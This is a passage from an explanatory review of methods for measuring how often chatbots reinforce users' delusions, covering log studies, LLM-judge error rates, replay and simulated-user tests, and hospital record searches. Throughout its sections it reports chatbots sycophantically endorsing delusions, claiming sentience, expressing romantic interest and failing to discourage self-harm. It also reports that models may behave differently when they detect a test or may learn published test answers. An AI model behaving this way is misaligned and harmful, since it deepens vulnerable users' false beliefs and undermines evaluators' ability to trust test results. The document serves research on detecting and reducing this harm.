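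For rare and serious codes, people can read every flagged message. Two of the researchers did this for suicidal and violent thoughts, keeping 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removes false alarms but does not find messages that the judge missed.

### A search of 1.5 million conversations

To speed up their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues used models to analyse 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out those with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233 (7.35%). Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded the potential for disempowerment in these from none to severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Models then summarised and grouped the conversations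 so that the researchers could study patterns without reading the originals.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,140), and actual distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% (about 720). Some conversations in the second group may fall outside the first, because a conversation with only moderate potential could also show actual distortion. These figures also include more than delusions. Among the moderate and severe cases, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt, so a conversation in which a chatbot assured a user that his ex-girlfriend definitely wanted him back could be counted.

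Most users who showed signs of actual distortion expressed continued belief rather than regret. Sharma and colleagues infer that these users had not recognised the distortion, which makes this the most direct evidence in any large log study that users fail to notice such harm. They do not give the exact proportion of users who did this, and users who changed their minds a week later might never have returned to the conversation to say so.

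They also say that their estimates of actual harm are probably a lower bound, since people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. The screening step may also have caused an undercount. In a test on 5,000 user-rated conversations, it discarded 11.7% of those that Opus would have graded moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. If it discarded conversations with severe reality distortion at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the 0.076% figure to about 0.086%. The screen also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, which may have excluded some people who were planning to attack an imagined persecutor.

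False alarms raise the estimate, so it is a lower bound only if Opus missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. If Opus wrongly found actual distortion in one conversation in 4,000, these errors would account for about half of the 0.048%. The researchers refined this part of the judge on only a handful of positive examples. They argue that a judge prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones while they were looking for those examples. That is a fair reason to rule out frequent false alarms, but it cannot rule out an error rate of one in 4,000.

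The check on the severity grades was larger but still modest, with one person grading 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

A judge may also share the chatbot's faults. Every chatbot in the study was a version of Claude, and so were both models the researchers tested as judges. If Claude's training has made it too ready to accept a sincere-sounding story, a Claude chatbot may accept the story and a Claude judge may then fail to flag the reply. The test of the screening step could not reveal this fault because it compared one Claude model with another. Moore and colleagues used a Google model to judge conversations that were mostly with OpenAI models. Using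 another company's model is safer, but models trained on much the same text may still make some of the same mistakes. Researchers could have models from two companies score the same sample, then send clinicians the cases on which the models disagree and some on which they agree.

### What companies publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, of Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, which would make about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many showed such signs.

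These figures count people who seem unwell, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. They would include someone whose psychosis began years before ChatGPT existed if he described his symptoms to it, even if it gave him excellent advice. They could also miss people like Helen's hypothetical counterpart, who calmly believes that her AI partner is a real man, because her messages might not look like an emergency.

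OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and it did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of those methods. It reported that clinicians judging whether the model's replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well anyone could tell from a log which users were psychotic.

Under California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The law does not require figures on delusions. Referral counts are also hard to interpret, because they can rise when more users are suicidal, when the service grows or when detection improves. An operator with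 a poor detector would report few referrals, which could be mistaken for low risk.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose delusion reinforcement has occurred in 0.05% of conversations, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995. Among 1 million conversations:

| | Reinforcement occurred | It did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 400 | 4,998 | 5,398 |
| Judge does not flag | 100 | 994,502 | 994,602 |
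| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The judge is correct about 99.5% of conversations, but only 7% of its flags are right. The raw rate of 0.54% is almost 11 times the true rate. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

With these values, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true figure:

(0.0054 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0005, or 0.05%

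But a tiny error in the assumed specificity ruins the correction.

| Specificity the researcher assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.994 | −0.08% |
| 0.995 (the true value) | 0.05% |
| 0.996 | 0.18% |

Assuming a specificity of 0.996 instead of 0.995 more than triples the estimate, and assuming 0.994 makes it negative. To measure specificity to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 19,000 conversations in which no reinforcement occurred. The study of Claude checked 50 conversations, and the study of the 19 users checked 560 messages.

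Having people read a random sample of the flags is more efficient. If clinicians read 1,000 of the 5,398 and confirm 74, then about 7.4% of flags are correct, and flagged true cases make up about 0.04% of all conversations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03% to 0.05%). This estimate needs no assumption about specificity, but it leaves out the 100 cases that the judge missed.

The 100 cases the judge missed are hard to find because they are hidden among nearly a million unflagged conversations. Reading 10,000 of these at random would find one on average. If the human readers wrongly see reinforcement in 1% of harmless conversations, they would also report about 100 false cases. The judge's scores can narrow the search. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 10,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. Reading 1,000 of those at random would find about eight. At least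 two people should confirm each case.

A change in the rate of harm is easier to measure than the rate itself, so a company may be able to tell whether a new model has made harm more common even if it cannot tell how common the harm is. If a new version of the chatbot doubles the true rate from 0.05% to 0.10%, the raw rate rises only from 0.54% to 0.58%, but with a million conversations for each version, that rise is nearly four times its standard error. Dividing the rise by 0.795, the denominator of the formula, gives an increase of 0.05 percentage points. Using a specificity of 0.996 hardly changes this result, because the same error affects both rates and cancels out.

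Comparing two versions of a chatbot requires a judge that is equally accurate for both. If the new version writes more fantasy stories, false alarms may rise even though nobody is harmed. Changes in who uses the chatbot can also mislead. In conversations that Claude users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. New models released shortly before may have caused the increase, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Releasing the new version to a random half of users would help separate the model's effect from changes in users over time.

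### Fiction and role-play

Judges can mistake fiction for delusion, because a novelist and a man with a delusion can send a chatbot the same sentence. Both studies instructed their judges to exclude messages the user knew to be fiction, but judges do not always recognise them. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to separate role-play from sincere statements, and still advise caution about any rate that rests on an LLM judge alone. Their judge received each message with only the three before it, so it lacked the context when a user had set up a story 50 messages earlier.

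Excluding everything that looks like fiction would also lose real cases. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. The early messages in such logs may be ordinary storytelling, and a judge that labels the whole conversation as fiction because of them would miss the change.

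A better approach is to code each stretch of a conversation as clearly fictional, clearly sincere or unclear, and to report prevalence with and without the unclear ones. Coders can look for signs that a user's belief extends beyond the story, such as asking whether to tell his wife about the character, spending money on its behalf or becoming frightened when he is away from the screen. Affection alone does not show that a user holds a false belief. Helen may tell her AI partner every evening that she loves it while knowing that it is a program, and a code for romantic interest would flag her each time.

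### What the log leaves out

The log of the 19-year-old who stopped taking his antipsychotic tablets could show a chatbot encouraging him to skip doses, but not whether he had skipped them. Users sometimes report what they have done, but someone who quits his job because of a delusion may have no reason to mention it. Journalists had already investigated and corroborated the events described in some of Moore and colleagues' logs. Most logs have not been corroborated this way, so researchers would need to ask the user or an informant, or look at other records.

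An exported log also doesn't contain everything the user saw. ChatGPT users can ask for a new reply or edit an earlier message, and each change creates a separate branch of the conversation. Moore and colleagues followed only one branch. In that branch, a user who asked for the same answer six times until the chatbot agreed with him would appear to have asked once.

One person may also use several accounts or several chatbots. Brooks consulted both ChatGPT and Gemini, and Gemini's answer helped end the episode, so his ChatGPT log alone would not explain his recovery. In one group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, people who believed they had a cosmic mission often cited replies from other AI systems as evidence for it, a pattern that no single company can see in full.

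When people use more than one account, a study can count too many affected users or too few. Suppose it counts each account with at least 20 flagged messages a month as one affected user. It would count a man with 30 on each of two accounts twice, and would miss a man with 15 on each, although he has 30 in total. When a family shares an account, a teenager's horror stories and her father's fears about his employer may look like the thoughts of one very disturbed person. Researchers can judge the size of these errors by asking a random sample of users how many accounts and chatbots they use.

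### Who may read the conversations

All these checks require people to read conversations that users thought were private. Sharma and colleagues limited this by having models process the main sample and summarise groups of conversations, so no human read the raw text. They drew their validation sample from conversations that users had submitted with a rating. This protects privacy, but a judge's accuracy may differ between rated conversations and the rest.

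Moore and colleagues obtained consent and replaced names, email addresses and telephone numbers with invented ones, and they do not plan to release the full logs. Requiring consent biases the sample, because people who suspect they are under surveillance are unlikely to hand over their messages. The people with the least insight may therefore be the least likely to appear in the sample used to test a judge. Families can sometimes share a log when the user cannot; one of the 19 users had died by suicide.

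Human reading is also slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Measuring prevalence takes much less reading than finding everyone in danger, since a random sample of a few thousand conversations may be enough. But readers who come across someone in danger need a way to get that person help, which is difficult if the researchers have removed all identifying information from the logs. A company could keep the key that links each log to an account and let its crisis staff use it only when a reader reports an immediate risk.

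Moore and colleagues recommend that companies use secure repositories to share anonymised cases with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These cases would be especially useful for studying unrecognised harm. Researchers would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations, because they couldn't find what the company's judge had missed if the repository contained only flagged conversations.

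## Testing how models respond to delusional users

Researchers can send a chatbot the kind of messages a delusional user writes and grade its replies, without waiting for harm to appear in users' logs. These tests don't rely on users' reports about themselves, so it doesn't matter whether users would deny the harm, overlook it or blame something else. Developers can also run them before releasing a model. OpenAI did not require such tests for sycophancy before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

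These tests measure exposure, meaning how often someone in a given situation would receive a reply that confirms a delusion or ignores a danger. They can't show whether anyone would believe the reply or act on it, which requires studying users.

### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the conversations of 18 of the 19 users whose logs Jared Moore's team had already coded. They split each transcript into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for those where the original chatbot most often showed a particular behaviour. After checking the candidates by hand, they kept 589 conversation histories.

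The model under test receives the conversation history up to and including the user's first message in a stretch, and writes a reply. It then receives the history up to and including the user's next message and writes another. The history always contains the original chatbot's replies, not the tested model's own. A stretch with ten user messages therefore produces ten separate replies, each to a real message in its original context.

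An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour being tested. A reply counts as showing the behaviour if its score reaches a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour. The tested model's result is the share of its replies that reach the cutoff. Of the 16 behaviours, five are forms of sycophancy, four concern delusions (such as endorsing one or claiming to be sentient), three concern the relationship with the user, and two concern helping with violence or self-harm. The other two, discouraging violence and discouraging self-harm, are desirable.

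| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

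Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it also discouraged self-harm less often than any other model. A company that tested only for endorsement of delusions might have considered it one of the safest models.

Newer and larger models did not always do better. Across all four delusional behaviours, the rate rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for its successor GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better, at 11.2%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before replying made no clear difference. In its reasoning text, a larger Qwen model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing, which suggests one way that reasoning can fail.

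Some of the replies counted in these results are harmless. When a user announced 30 days of sobriety, a GPT-5.4 model congratulated them and scored 10 out of 10 for positive affirmation, one of the sycophancy behaviours. About two thirds of the replies counted in GPT-5.4's 15.6% involved metaphysical themes, and only a few endorsed a delusion. Results for single behaviours are therefore more informative than the category averages.

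### Why GPT-4o looked better the second time

GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the replies in the original transcripts. When Moore and colleagues ran it again on the same histories, its rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the originals. This difference does not show that GPT-4o had become safer.

The team chose its histories by starting with the top tenth for each behaviour. Rates in histories chosen this way can fall on retesting even if the chatbot has not changed. For example, if a chatbot endorsed a delusion in half of its replies at random, some stretches of ten replies would contain nine endorsements and others only two. If researchers kept only the top tenth of stretches, the endorsement rate in them would be about 77%. When the same chatbot answered the same messages again, the rate would fall back to 50%.

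Selection may not explain the whole gap. People had used GPT-4o in an app, with the developer's hidden instructions and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations, and the replay included neither. It also used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering. The test may therefore understate how often delusional behaviour occurs in real use.

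The fairest way to judge GPT-5.4 is to compare it with the rerun of GPT-4o, since both wrote fresh replies to the same messages. The difference is large, at 34.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 42), but only half the apparent improvement over the original transcripts. The comparison on discouraging self-harm is biased in the original chatbots' favour, because the team picked stretches of conversation in which those chatbots had discouraged it at least once.

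### How longer conversations change the replies

Twenty messages is short compared with the conversations that worry clinicians, so Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier messages before each stretch. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

The evidence for this rise is limited. It comes from the conversations of at most six users, and the percentage for the longer length includes only histories with a full 350 earlier messages, so the two percentages cover different sets of conversations. Some of the apparent failures may also be replies to messages that did not mention self-harm, because the score covers every user message in a stretch.

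A separate analysis suggests that each extra 100 messages in a conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. Both effects held after the researchers allowed for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm.

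Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that more context can also make replies safer. One of them had played a fictional user called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant, in which Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The team gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by test messages, such as one about a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply's risk and safety from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it.

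GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no context to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. With the full conversation as context, it told Lee that it was an emergent mind. But GPT-5.2 Instant's average safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 after 116. Both models used Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell. A test with no context would have understated the danger of GPT-4o and the strengths of the other two. However, the averages come from only 12 test messages, each answered once by each model at each context length.

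The two studies may not conflict. In *DelusionEval*, a model usually has several earlier messages even before the researchers add any, and these may be enough to show that the user is unwell. The first few dozen messages could help a model identify a delusion, while hundreds more could make it less likely to challenge it. Researchers could test this by running the same models on one set of conversations at many lengths.

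### Simulated users

Real transcripts are scarce and private, so most tests use invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 scripted conversations. In each one, the user sends 12 fixed messages that move from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a plan to act on it. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the scripts and disguises them as ordinary requests in the other half.

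An LLM judge scored replies from eight models, giving 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for neither confirming nor denying it, and 2 for validating it. The average score was 0.91. Models suggested professional or social support in only 37% of the turns where this was scored, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse on the disguised scripts.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average in that test, at 0.26, but was among the worst models in a later one. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models one message a day for 30 days from a scripted user who was stressed, sleepless and slowly became psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies, and on their scale Claude Sonnet 4 never moved beyond naive engagement with what the user said. The tests used different scripts, raters and scales, so they do not contradict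 each other, but reading only one would give the wrong idea of the model.

Sterna and colleagues also found that a model can recognise a crisis without giving useful advice. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently describing the user's state in clinical terms, but it never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3, which the researchers consider premature. That advice could be a false alarm for a user who was only tired and worried. A test that includes only delusional users cannot count such false alarms, so it should also include people who are well.

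In the tests by Au Yeung and Sterna, the user's next message is the same whatever the chatbot replies. Other researchers have a second language model play the user, so the conversation can change course. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a model played 30 characters based on 40 reported cases. Each character appeared in matched conversations, equally distressed in both but delusional in only one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the delusion from that of the distress.

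The researchers called a reply "unsafe empathy" if it validated the user's feelings while also confirming a delusion or enabling harm. For example, a chatbot might tell a frightened man that his fear makes sense because his neighbours really are spying on him. Among the four models with downloadable weights, 73% to 81% of the replies that validated feelings were unsafe when the user was delusional, compared with 28% to 38% when the user was only distressed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns.

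The weaker models could still detect the distress. When the researchers asked for a distress rating before each reply, the models gave similar ratings with and without the delusion. But when users talked of harming themselves or others, OLMo-3-7B directed them to support in 37.2% of turns without a delusion and 8.3% with one. Asking a model whether a user is in distress may therefore reveal little about how it will reply.

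*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) measured the simulated user's language instead of the chatbot's replies. For each simulated user, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano five Reddit posts by a real person and told it to imitate that person in a 34-turn conversation with another model. Some of these people had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations or feelings of unreality, and others did not discuss mental health. A classifier rated how much each of the simulated user's messages resembled posts from those forums. Ratings for simulated users based on the first group rose by an average of 233% relative to ratings for those based on the second, which stayed level or fell.

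The rise does not show that anyone's delusion grew. A message about feeling unreal could score highly, even though people who feel this way often know that it is only a feeling. GPT-5-nano might also have drifted towards its character's favourite subjects whatever the chatbot said. But the rise was much smaller when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to the user's current score, which is some evidence that the replies mattered.

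### Results for newer models

The largest evaluation so far comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. On 31 August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so these figures do not show how often models reinforce delusions or mania in ordinary conversations.

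Axios' *Study* (2026) notes that newer models increasingly combine help and harm in one reply. A chatbot may urge a user to seek support and then write the delusional story they asked for. A judge that checked only for a referral would pass that reply.

*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) reports a small test on Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. Instructing the models to be honest made them challenge a simulated user's claims, but they went back to agreeing within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Most of the experiments used only Haiku 5.5, so they provide little evidence about newer models in general. The results suggest that a test should continue for several turns after a model first corrects the user.

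### What these tests miss

A replay cannot show how the user would have reacted to a different reply. Allan Brooks gave up his theory soon after Gemini rejected it. If researchers replayed his ChatGPT log with a model that rejected the theory on the first day, his next message would still be a response to ChatGPT's praise. The replay would record the good reply, but not whether it would have spared him the roughly three weeks of conversation that followed. A replay can also make a bad model look better than it is, because the model never continues from its own mistakes.

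Simulated users can react to a model's replies, but they may not react as real people would. Aquilina and colleagues instructed every simulated user to go through set stages of worsening distress, so even an excellent reply could not end the crisis. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots. This should make the wording of their messages more realistic, but it cannot show whether simulated users change their minds when real users would.

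Using AI models as judges introduces further errors. GPT-5.1 agreed only moderately with human raters on the behaviours in *DelusionEval*, and a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. This is unlikely to explain all of those models' good results, because human raters in Nicholls and colleagues' study also gave GPT-5.2 the lowest risk score. In *Lost in Delusion*, the judge agreed well with people about safety (0.72 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about empathy (0.31 to 0.55), so the figures for unsafe empathy are less certain.

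Models may also behave differently if the text contains signs that they are being tested. To protect privacy, Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented ones, sometimes clumsily, so that one user appears to be looking forward to "a Angela Crane cruise".

Developers can train on published tests, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Au Yeung and colleagues put all 16 of their scripts online, which lets others check the work but could also let a model learn the right answers. To detect this, researchers could keep half of their scripts private. If a model endorsed delusions in 5% of its replies to the public half and 25% to the private half, its score on the public half would be a poor guide to how it responds to new users.

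### Linking a score to harm

Researchers can't use a test score to measure harm unless they know how often real users encounter the situations in the test. Two chatbots with the same score could cause different amounts of harm if one chatbot's users encounter those situations more often.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the test that endorse a delusion | 40% | 10% |
| Messages a delusional user sends each week | 50 | 300 |
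| Endorsing replies that user receives each week | 20 | 30 |

Chatbot B scores much better, but its users receive more endorsements of their delusions because they talk to it more. Researchers would also need to know how many people with delusions use each chatbot, and whether each one endorses delusions as often in long conversations as in the test.

Researchers would then have to show that fewer endorsements of delusions lead to less harm, because improving a measure linked to harm does not always reduce the harm itself. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A chatbot that contradicts every delusion might similarly do harm by driving some users to a more agreeable competitor.

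Chatbots with equal scores may also affect people differently. Nicholls and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Claude's replies were warmer, while GPT-5.2 relied on lists and formal language. The test cannot show whether warmth helps a user accept a correction or deepens their dependence on the chatbot.

A company could test whether scores predict harm by releasing versions with different scores to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the outcomes. Those outcomes would have to be measured independently of the test, for example through clinicians' ratings of delusional conviction or confirmed losses of sleep, money or work. If lower scores went with less harm across several versions, researchers could use that relationship to predict the result for the next version and then check the prediction.

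## Checking against medical records and users' later accounts

Researchers can check a survey answer, a relative's report or a flagged conversation against the user's medical records and against what the user says after recovering. Both kinds of evidence arrive late. Allan Brooks's episode lasted about three weeks, whereas Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched more than three years of patients' records for cases of AI psychosis and published the results in October 2026.

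### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

The Vanderbilt team began its search after clinicians there noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers classed 28 of them (0.013%) as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked to chatbot use.

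*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers found these patients. They searched the records for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", then excluded anyone whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 patients. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used AI in ways the raters considered neutral, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

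Those last 28 served as a comparison group. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have been incorporating the technology of their time into their delusions for over a century. A man who believes that an AI is reading his thoughts may never have used a chatbot. A researcher who counted every psychotic patient whose notes mentioned AI would have reported 73 cases instead of 28.

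Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of the comparison group. The 32-percentage-point gap is uncertain because there were so few patients (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 57). Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. But first episodes usually happen to young people, who may use chatbots more. Clinicians also tend to take a fuller history from a new patient, and might have found chatbot use in some of the comparison group if they had asked.

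The raters also judged what part AI had played, using four roles: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object. *What to make of AI psychosis* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes a similar scheme that John Torous and two colleagues proposed in *The Lancet*. In 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases (64%), the chatbot was rated an amplifier, meaning that it worsened symptoms the patient already had. In 21% it was the object of the delusion, and it was rarely a catalyst that set off new symptoms. Seventeen patients were in a first episode, so the chatbot must have amplified existing symptoms in at least seven of them. That is quite possible, because strange ideas can build up for months before anyone sees a doctor.

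Nobody has clinically validated this rating system. To tell an amplifier from a catalyst, a rater has to know whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first, and emergency department notes may not date either. The 64% is best read as the raters' impression of the notes. The researchers who wrote the *Lancet* scheme have reservations about the popular label, and Torous says that what clinics are seeing seems very different from press descriptions.

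Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. The excess fits the researchers' suggestion that the model's sycophancy played a part, but it could also be because many more people were using chatbots by then and doctors had started to hear about the problem.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

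Olsen and colleagues at Aarhus University ran a similar search in Denmark, but looked for any kind of psychiatric harm. They searched 10.7 million clinical notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT supplied at their request. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes separately and agreed that 38 patients showed signs of possible harm.

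| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in care | 215,712 | 53,974 |
| What counted as a case | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | Any symptoms to which a chatbot may have contributed |
| Cases | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (0.070%) |
| Cases involving delusions | 28 (0.013%) | 11 (0.020%) |

Six of the other Danish cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, including use of a chatbot to count calories. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. Danish privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing the 38 cases in detail, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is in each one.

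The similarity between the two rates for delusions may be a coincidence. The Danish search did not include "AI" or the name of any chatbot except ChatGPT. At Vanderbilt, "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, so the Danish search terms could have missed some of the others.

### Why records miss cases

A harmed user appears in a study like these only if they see a clinician, chatbots come up, and the clinician records this in words that a search will find. Few cases may meet all three conditions. In the support-group accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, only 55 of 185 (30%) mentioned that the user had seen a health professional. Others may have seen one without saying so, but people who report harm to a support group have probably been affected more badly than most.

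Suppose 300 of 1,000 harmed users see a clinician. Clinicians discuss chatbots with 60 of them and mention a chatbot by a searchable name in the notes for 30. A search of the records would then find 3% of the cases. If clinicians started asking every patient about chatbots and nothing else changed, the search would find 150 cases instead of 30, and harm could easily appear to have increased fivefold.

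The Danish clinicians did not routinely ask patients about chatbot use. Surveys reviewed in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that between 25% and 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. If 25% of the Danish patients had done so, that would be about 13,500 people, but chatbots appear in the notes of 126. The true figure could be well below 13,500, because the surveys covered the general public or chatbot users in other countries and the Danish study began before ChatGPT existed. However, it would have to be very far below 13,500 for the notes to be close to complete.

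Kahlon and colleagues point out that patients who admit to using a chatbot may still not reveal what they told it. A note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT in the evenings" would probably count as neutral, whatever the conversations contained. The 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip his medication would not have appeared in any search of his records until he confided in a peer-support worker. Shah and Morrin advise clinicians to ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what, and how this affects their work and relationships. Records would be much more useful for research if clinicians asked every patient these questions and recorded negative answers too.

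### Why records can include too many

Some recorded cases may have little to do with chatbots. A mother who has read about AI psychosis may tell a psychiatrist that ChatGPT caused her son's breakdown, and the psychiatrist may write this down without seeing the conversations. But her son may have started talking to the chatbot all night because he was already manic and could not sleep. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, says that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. In the case Shah and Morrin describe, clinicians thought the chatbot had contributed but was not the main cause. A database with a single box for "AI-related" would record that case the same way as one in which the chatbot caused most of the harm.

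Later accounts of the Danish results were less cautious than the study itself. Olsen and colleagues wrote that their cases were by no means evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research*, a press release, calls the cases "only the tip of the iceberg" and reports that such notes have clearly become more common. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) then described the study as finding that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist who reads such a summary may be quicker to blame a chatbot in the next patient's notes, which later researchers will then count.

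Researchers can partly check whether a rise in notes about harm reflects more harm by comparing it with notes about harmless use, such as patients using ChatGPT for recipes or company. If both kinds of note rise equally fast, growing use and more frequent questions from clinicians are probably enough to explain the rise. If only the notes about harm rise, either harm has become more common or clinicians have begun to write about chatbots mainly when they suspect harm. Researchers could also remove every mention of AI from the notes before asking raters to date the first symptoms, so that what the raters had read about chatbots could not influence the dates they chose.

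### Comparing 0.013% with other figures

Vanderbilt's 0.013% and OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania could both be correct. The two percentages are shares of different groups over different periods, and Vanderbilt's is based on clinicians' diagnoses while OpenAI's is based on signs in messages. Such figures can differ widely even when they all describe the same people, as the example of an invented city shows.

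The city has 400,000 chatbot users, who hold 2 million conversations a week. Over three years, 20,000 residents receive mental health care. In that time a chatbot reinforces the delusions of 400 users for about eight weeks each, so about 20 are affected in any given week, each holding ten conversations. Of the 400 affected users, 120 receive mental health care, and clinicians mention the chatbot in the notes of six.

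| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases among patients | 6 of 20,000 | 0.03% |
| Actual cases among patients | 120 of 20,000 | 0.6% |
| Users affected at some point in three years | 400 of 400,000 | 0.1% |
| Users affected in a given week | 20 of 400,000 | 0.005% |
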